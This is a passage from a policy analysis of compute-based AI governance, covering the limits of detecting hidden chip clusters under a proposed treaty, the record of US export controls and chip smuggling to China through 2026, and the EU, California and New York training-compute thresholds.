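| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 H100e | 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Allowed |

Enforcing the treaty would therefore require finding clusters much smaller than satellites can reliably detect. Scher and colleagues rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, rewards for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections to find them. These tools work well when a government wants to find the chips in its own country, but they are much weaker if the government is hiding them.

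Better algorithms would make the problem worse. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a single H100 could do more than 16 could at the start. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, which would require controlling ideas and people, which are harder to control than chips.

Inspections have worked for other weapons and dangerous materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the AI treaty lacks political support. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out MIRI's more modest goal of an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and technology that would let countries halt AI development if they later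 decided to.

Critics worry that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far riskier in this respect, because it could leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligent AI. Barnett and Scher were less confident six months earlier. They rated the risk of harmful permanent rule as medium for a halt and for light regulation like today's, and as high only for a US government project to dominate AI.

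The treaty would also concentrate power in the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of its governing council, each with a veto, so every other country would depend on the goodwill of both.

### Example: a one-gigawatt site

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the computing power of a new data center that draws 1 GW in total. The site could hold about 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 1 million H100e. Amazon's Indiana campus, which uses Trainium chips, has about 640,000 H100e per gigawatt. A regulator that didn't know the type of chip could overestimate the site's computing power by more than half. The table shows what it could learn with different regulatory powers.

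| Question | From outside | With a registry and the operator's records | With inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is it, and how large? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much compute does it have? | Roughly | Yes, if the records are honest | Yes |
| Who is using it? | Often not | Yes, for direct customers | Yes |
| Is it training a model? | No | Probably | Probably |
| How large was a training run? | Only an upper limit | Yes, if it all ran there | Yes, if it all ran there |
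| What data and safety tests did the developer use? | No | No | Only with access to its code and data |
| Is the model dangerous? | No | No | Not without testing the model |

At half its top speed, a site with 1 million H100e performs about 10²¹ FLOP per second, so in two months it could complete a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's. A regulator could use this upper limit to rule out a much larger run in that time, unless the developer was also using other sites.

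Proving that a site had done nothing forbidden is much harder. The MIRI treaty would set a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the whole site could pass in 17 minutes. One percent of its chips could pass it in 28 hours while the rest served ordinary customers. An inspector who visited once a month would probably miss this, so the treaty would need continuous monitoring of nearly every chip.

If the regulator found a violation, it could order the operator to cut off the customer, or it could have the site's power disconnected. Both require legal authority where the site is located. A foreign government could block further chip sales to the site, but the chips already there would keep running.

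## What have export controls on chips achieved?

US export controls have probably left China with far fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have bought, but they have gaps. Smuggled chips provided about a third of the AI compute inside China at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies rented a similar amount or more in other countries. The controls are the largest real-world test of using chips to steer AI, although the United States designed them to hold back a rival rather than to make AI safer.

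### How the rules changed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | What the rule covered | Technical limit |
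|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips for China | TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023 | Chips for China | TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if TPP per square millimeter is 5.92 or more |
| January 2025 | Chips for most of the world | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027 for most countries |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 and similar chips for China | Memory or link speed equal to the H20's |
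| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for China | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centers that serve Chinese companies | More than 12 million TPP in total for those companies |

Nvidia twice designed chips to fit just under the limits. The 2022 rule blocked the A100 and H100, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that these had roughly the same arithmetic speed but slower links. A year later, BIS stopped their sale by dropping the link test, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia then made the H20, which had a TPP of only 2,368 but was suited to inference because its memory was faster than the H100's. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before BIS required a license for them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States relented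 in July 2025, but by then China had begun to discourage imports itself.

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, during its last days in office. The rule exempted about 18 close allies, capped chip sales to most other countries, and controlled the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some AI models. Chip companies and several governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

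President Trump went further in December 2025 and cleared sales of the H200 to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia had to bring the chips through the United States first so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

Washington approved about ten Chinese buyers of Nvidia's H200, but few chips arrived. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing was now the obstacle, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

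Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Its acting chief executive gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The article also cites a report that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at about $25,600 each those chips would be worth $15 billion, six times the quarter's licensed sales.

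### The rules in force in December 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US officials began to map these rentals in August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. BIS (2026) then issued a rule and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

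The rule took effect on November 19. A seller now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centers. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license.

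The limit of 12 million TPP is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s or four racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At half their top speed, the H100s would need about 21 years to train a model the size of Grok 4.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule. Licensing sales to these five countries revives part of that rule's approach, but it is now based on the risk that chips will be sent on to China rather than on a worldwide quota.

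Suppliers reacted within weeks. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Some data center owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans on hold.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

Limits on chip sales would achieve little if China could easily make equivalent chips. The October 2022 rules therefore also restricted equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced memory or processors at 16 nanometers or below. American companies make many of the machines these factories need, but not the lithography machines that print the circuits, so the United States had to persuade its allies to restrict exports too.

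The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023 it also began requiring licenses for the most capable of ASML's older machines, and Japan did the same for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. China could still buy less advanced machines, which SMIC uses to make AI chips.

Taiwan's role in the controls mostly involves TSMC, which stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 under an earlier US rule. TSMC later made some chips for customers without knowing about their links to Huawei. In January 2025 BIS began to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is meant for AI data centers unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show this. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025.

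In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that South Korean companies make with American technology. The memory restriction now seems to be the tightest of the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Patel is more optimistic about China's own memory makers and expects a large increase in Chinese chip output that year.

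### What happened to sales and computing power

Before the controls, Nvidia's chips made up about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China was also one of Nvidia's largest markets. Nvidia's annual reports show how its importance fell:

| Nvidia's financial year | Revenue from China and Hong Kong | Share of total revenue |
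|---|---|---|
| To January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| To January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| To January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| To January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

The figures include gaming chips and count sales by billing location. Over three years, sales to China more than doubled in dollars because Nvidia kept selling chips designed to comply with the rules. China's share still halved because sales to the rest of the world grew faster. Sales to China fell sharply only after the H20 restriction. In the quarter to October 2026, the $2.4 billion of licensed sales equaled 2% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Nvidia assumes no data center compute sales to China in its forecast for the following quarter.

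A rough calculation suggests how much compute China lost. Nvidia used to say China accounted for 20% to 25% of its data center revenue. Had China bought the same share of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia sold by the end of 2025, it would have received about 2.6 million to 3.3 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that China acquired about 1.2 million H100e from all legal and domestic sources, plus roughly 660,000 through smuggling.

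On these numbers, the controls cut the compute inside China by roughly 28% to 43%, and by more if Chinese chips would have added to the Nvidia total without them. This estimate attributes the whole change to the controls, but China's share would probably have fallen anyway because American companies began to spend so much on AI after 2022.

Chinese companies recovered much of the lost compute by renting chips. ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute these companies could use, including chips in other countries. One analyst counted chips and reached about 2.7 million H100e. Another, who had not seen that result, estimated how much compute China's AI services needed and reached 2.8 million, but admitted to a good deal of guessing.

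If the total was 2.7 million H100e and 1.9 million were in China, Chinese companies were renting about 800,000 abroad. Rented and smuggled chips would make up just over half of the total. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts their share at almost half. Either figure explains why the November 2026 rule concentrates on remote access.

### Shortages and the gap between models

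Chinese developers have said openly that they lack chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

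Prices are better evidence of a shortage than Chinese developers' statements, because developers have a reason to blame shortages when they fall behind. Epoch AI finds that smuggled chips could sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay that much if legal chips, including Huawei's, met their needs.

China is closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. There is no comparable figure from before the controls, so this estimate doesn't show whether the controls widened the gap.

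A shortage of chips would produce a lag of roughly that length. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, puts American compute at about six times the amount available to Chinese companies. If Chinese compute grows 2.6-fold a year, like the world's, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year, Chinese developers would make up a sixfold difference in about ten months. Under the same assumptions, doubling the compute gap would add only about four months to the lag.

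This treats each country as a single developer and ignores what Chinese companies learn from American models. But it helps explain why a large difference in chips has produced only a modest difference in models.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of smuggling differ in what they count and how they count it.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
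| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Juniewicz, one country only | 2024–2025 | $3 billion | Not given |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to late 2026 | More than 1.5 GW | Not given |

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, scaled up from known smuggling cases to estimate that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. ChinaTalk extended this estimate into 2025.

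Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two independent ways:

- **Chips that went missing.** It added up public allegations, discounted them because some may be false, and then scaled the total up for cases that nobody has discovered. This gave about 530,000 H100e.
- **Chips on sale in China.** It multiplied the number of sellers that journalists had found by the likely volume per seller, then allowed for sales outside that market. This gave about 700,000 H100e.

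A blend of the two gives the 660,000. The most uncertain part is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI guesses 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Known smuggling allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e, but two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. In a 2025 audit, Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, though it later said it had located substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without its chips, the total would fall to about 171,000 H100e.

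Trade statistics provide a way to check for smuggling without relying on allegations. Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Nanos and colleagues use similar data and find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Because customs records don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues rely on the average price per unit, which was far too high for ordinary servers.

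If their total of 1.5 GW refers to the power of whole sites filled with Blackwell chips, it equals about 1.5 million H100e. That is near the top of Epoch AI's range, but the total covers most of another year. Smuggling is therefore large by any of these estimates, though they differ by a factor of several. Even the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range is about seven times the 40,000 or so H200s that Grunewald estimates China received under American licenses.

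### Enforcement and the Senate hearing

Enforcement has been slow. Prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March 2026, although the servers in the case had been moving since at least spring 2025. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted buyers on November 23, 2026, more than a year after newspapers first reported suspicions about Megaspeed. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had delayed the listing for months while other officials pressed for it.

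Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was strengthening its safeguards. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that the hearing was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of it.

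The admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't help estimate its size. The senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and about Chinese companies' use of chips in Southeast Asia. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17.

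### Do the controls preserve a lead or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the main American advantage and that selling chips to China gives it away. IFP, a think tank, made this case against letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip more than twelve times as powerful as the H20. It added that when factories can't meet demand, every chip sold to China is one that an American company can't buy. Nvidia's recent results support this point. Its revenue doubled in a year with almost no revenue from China, and it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter, so the lost sales evidently haven't left it short of money for research.

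Huang and others reply that the controls push China toward self-reliance and that the United States would have more influence if Chinese developers depended on American chips. Some evidence supports this. Chinese chipmakers have taken much of the market that Nvidia lost, and their customers now have to make Chinese chips and software work.

But China's policy began long before the controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its first AI data center chip in 2018. More recently, China restricted the H20 and the H200 when the United States was willing to sell them. This weakens the view that sales would keep China dependent, since Beijing has shown that it will turn down chips to avoid dependence. The restrictions might also be a result of the controls, which showed Beijing that Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

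Restricting finished chips sends customers to Huawei, while restricting chipmaking equipment and memory limits how many chips it can make for them. Chinese chipmakers can therefore win most of their home market while producing very little by world standards, which is roughly the situation in 2026. The argument that export controls backfire is strongest against chip controls that come without effective controls on equipment.

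Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies. They show how much would have to go wrong for the controls to defeat their purpose.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Allows access to American chips through US cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
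| Enforces tight controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Tight controls give a larger American lead in either column. They would fail to increase it only if they caused Chinese production to grow fast instead of slowly. Even then, the ratio would be 5 to 1 under both policies. These are one firm's projections, and they end in 2030, while a strong Chinese chip industry could matter for decades.

China's chip output is still small and its buyers still want American chips, but the data can't yet show how fast its industry would have grown without the controls. Chinese memory production in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test. If it grows quickly despite the restrictions, the controls will have delayed China by a few years but created a lasting competitor.

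### Using the same controls for safety

Some supporters of export controls also defend them on safety grounds. *The Compute Coalition*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), argues that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race that they lead carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. Rhodium Group describes a related argument from Anthropic and others that the United States can risk slowing its own AI development only if China slows down too.

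Both arguments depend on what American companies do with the lead. The controls limit what Chinese companies can build, but they require nothing of American developers, who train most of the leading models. A developer could use an extra four months for safety tests or for a larger training run. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia would benefit from selling them chips.

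Smuggling is a bigger problem for limiting dangerous training than for keeping a rival behind. Even if a third of a rival's chips are smuggled, export controls can still keep it behind, because it has fewer chips than it wants. But one hidden cluster could be enough to defeat a limit on dangerous training. Running at half their top speed, 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days. Nobody could do this today because the smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, but a tenth of them in one place could do it in three months.

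The controls also changed with politics. In four years the United States banned Nvidia's best chips, allowed weaker versions, banned those, allowed them again, and then permitted a stronger chip in return for a 25% payment. A safety rule would have to be more stable, because companies and other governments would base long-term plans on it. The payment is a particular problem because it gives the government a financial interest in the sales it is supposed to restrict.

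Opposition to China has given the controls unusually broad support. Senator Tim Scott, a Republican, told the December hearing that both parties were "of one mind", and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, criticized the administration for being too lenient (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A safety rule would also restrict American companies, so it might not get the same support. It might also need China's cooperation, which is harder to get after years of restricting China's access to chips.

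Export controls have produced some tools that a safety regulator would need. The November 2026 rule makes sellers consider who will use a data center's chips and how much computing power those users will have, even when the owner is a different company. The rule targets Chinese customers, but sellers' records could also help a regulator find anyone with enough compute to train a very large model.

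## Do legal thresholds on training compute still work at this scale of spending?

Legal thresholds on training compute still work as an easy first filter, but fixed thresholds work less well every year. Rising spending pushes more models that are far behind the best above a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute and stay below it. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California, and New York will adopt California's figure in January 2027.

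### What the laws require

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

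California's SB 53 uses two tests, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

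Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report with each new model, on matters such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

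As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, a technique called distillation. The legislature then replaced the whole text with New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which copies California's two tests and leaves out distillation. The change also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

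| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Test for heavier duties | None | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and pay the regulator's costs |
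| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

The state penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, as the penalty clause in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) shows for California. A company that passes 10²⁶ FLOP with revenue of $400 million has duties but faces no such fine, so in practice the revenue test matters more than the compute test. The fines are also small for companies that meet the revenue test. Three percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in September 2026 would be about $2 billion, compared with California's $1 million fine.

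### The bills in Congress

Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before a developer could release an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, although a June draft from two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

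The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, bases its duties on the developer's size. One sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Another draft bill reportedly uses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October to the bill, which he said Anthropic had written. By his account, it would treat any model above that threshold as a frontier model and would eventually cover much smaller startups (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Sacks invests in startups, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP supports his prediction.

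### What it costs to reach the thresholds

An H100 has a top speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. During training it might do useful work at 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Meta's Llama 3.1 run achieved almost exactly this rate. At that speed:

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 70 million H100-hours

Developers achieve 20% to 60% of top speed in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), so the total would be between 47 million and 140 million hours. Using 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve that total.

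At $1.40 to $2.40 an hour for an H100, this would cost about $97 million to $167 million today. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every two and a half years, the same work will cost a third as much in 2030.

| Training compute | Cost in 2026 | Cost in 2030 | Share of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $10–17 million | $3–6 million | 1/20,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $97–167 million | $32–55 million | 1/2,000 |
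| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.0–1.7 billion | $320–550 million | 1/200 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | $10–17 billion | $3.2–5.5 billion | 1/20 |

The last column compares each figure with the largest training run that Epoch AI thinks will be feasible by 2030. The 2030 costs could be too low. Renting the chips for 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million in early 2024, and shortages have kept that price from falling since. If performance per dollar took five years to double, 10²⁶ FLOP would still cost $56 million to $96 million in 2030.

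The threshold is even smaller relative to the world's supply of compute. The 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could together perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three and a half hours. The roughly 42 million that existed by September 2026 would take about 100 minutes. On the spending paths to 2030, the world's chips in that year would take only four to ten minutes.

A single company could finish the run with a small share of the world's chips. It could do so in two months with about 48,000 H100s, or in about a month with a 100-megawatt site, a tenth the size of the largest campuses, full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

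### How many models will pass

The first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Two forecasts from that spring estimate how quickly others will follow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI started from the largest training run and estimated how many other models would come close to it.

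| Threshold | Date | Median number of models | Range | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2026 | 77 | 51–119 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2026 | 24 | 12–38 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10–80 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 | Epoch AI |
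| 10²⁷ FLOP | End of 2028 | 27 | 9–56 | Kumar and Manning |

The counts are cumulative. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch AI's run from a scenario where investment stalls to one where it booms. The two forecasts are nearly the same for the end of 2026, but Epoch AI's grows faster afterward and reaches 80 models about a year earlier.

Both figures could be too low because they cover only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. This matters more as a threshold falls behind the frontier, since a smaller share of the models above it will be notable. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later variants as one model, but a law might count them separately.

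On the other hand, Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of AI compute goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI probably used less than a quarter of its compute for final training runs. Any particular law would also cover only some of the models in the totals, since many Chinese models, for example, may never be sold in Europe or California.

Kumar and Manning warn that the number of models above these thresholds could strain regulators. Their median estimates imply about 48 new models above the EU's threshold in 2028, or roughly one a week, and about 34 above California's. An agency could easily read that many short reports. Testing each model thoroughly before release, as a licensing law might require, would take a much larger staff.

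Epoch AI finds that the number of models above a compute threshold depends more on how many models developers train and how they divide compute among them than on spending. Even in its low scenario for 2030, where the hardware for the largest cluster costs only $30 billion, 61 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2030, 10²⁶ FLOP would be an ordinary amount of training compute for a notable model.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

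Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a fixed threshold would miss dangerous models while burdening harmless ones. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and small recent models often outperform much larger old ones.

Heim and Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. In Kumar and Manning's summary, they argue that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this role because it is easy to measure and tends to rise with a model's abilities. A developer can also estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

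California's law works much like this. Compute and revenue determine which companies have to write a risk plan, and the plan must define the abilities that would make a model dangerous. This answers half of Hooker's objection, because wrongly including a harmless model puts little burden on its developer when the duties are light. It doesn't help with dangerous models that fall below the thresholds. Specialized biological models such as AlphaFold 2 can fall below all of them, and the state laws would exclude these models anyway because those laws cover only general-purpose models.

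As algorithms improve, compute thresholds will miss capable models more often. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in 2030. That is far below even the EU's threshold, and with cheaper chips the training run would cost around half a million dollars.

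Rising spending is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If it comes mostly from new abilities that nobody has studied, the threshold should rise with the largest models. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and rising thresholds depends partly on which kind of danger matters more. By the time a small developer can match a 2026 model, regulators should know much more about what such a model can do, but it could still be dangerous.

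### Ability gained after training

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Models can now solve harder problems by reasoning for longer before they answer, which uses compute at inference. If developers get more of their models' abilities this way, training compute becomes a weaker guide to what a model can do.

Part of this extra compute probably still counts toward the threshold, because the state laws include reinforcement learning, in which a model uses compute to attempt many problems during training. But the laws don't count compute used after training ends. A company could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under California's threshold, then run it a hundred times longer on each hard problem without becoming a frontier developer.

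One reply is that the owner has to pay for this ability every time it uses the model. Only someone with access to many chips could use it on a large scale, and cloud companies could spot such a customer in their billing records. Inference is therefore a smaller problem for rules based on who controls a lot of compute than for rules based on training. This reply will weaken if chips keep getting cheaper.

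Distillation is a narrower gap. A company that distills its own large model into a small one is already a frontier developer because it trained the large one, but a competitor that trains a small model on the large one's answers may not be. New York's original law would have covered such a model if its compute cost more than $5 million, but the final version does not.

Companies that build on someone else's model are mostly outside the state laws too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company doesn't become a frontier developer by using or hosting another developer's model or building applications on it. This protects many of the startups Sacks worries about, but not those that train their own large models.

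### Thresholds that rise with the frontier

A rising threshold could cover every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could update the threshold every three months. They estimate that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models in a typical year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so the regulator's workload would stay fairly steady.

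To set a threshold relative to the largest training run, the regulator would need to know the size of that run, but most developers now keep this information secret. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because a competitor's new model could change the threshold while they were training their own. Publishing the threshold a year ahead would solve the planning problem but make the threshold less exact.

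The more serious drawback is that models would leave the rule's scope without becoming any safer. If the largest run in 2030 used 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the rule would apply only from 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and would exempt a new model trained with twenty times as much compute as Grok 4.

### Tests based on revenue or spending

A revenue test is simple, and outsiders can check it for any company that publishes accounts. It also covers everything a large developer does, including inference and experiments, unless the law adds a compute test, as California's does. But it misses a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. Because California and New York use revenue from the previous calendar year, their laws would also be late to cover a company whose revenue grew very quickly.

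A fixed revenue threshold, like a fixed compute threshold, covers more companies as the industry grows. The $500 million threshold would be about 1/6,400 of the yearly sales needed to support $3 trillion of capex in 2030.

Spending on compute is a better test for developers without revenue. An earlier State Senate text of New York's law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million on frontier training in total. The $100 million total would also cover a developer that trained several models and kept each just below a limit.

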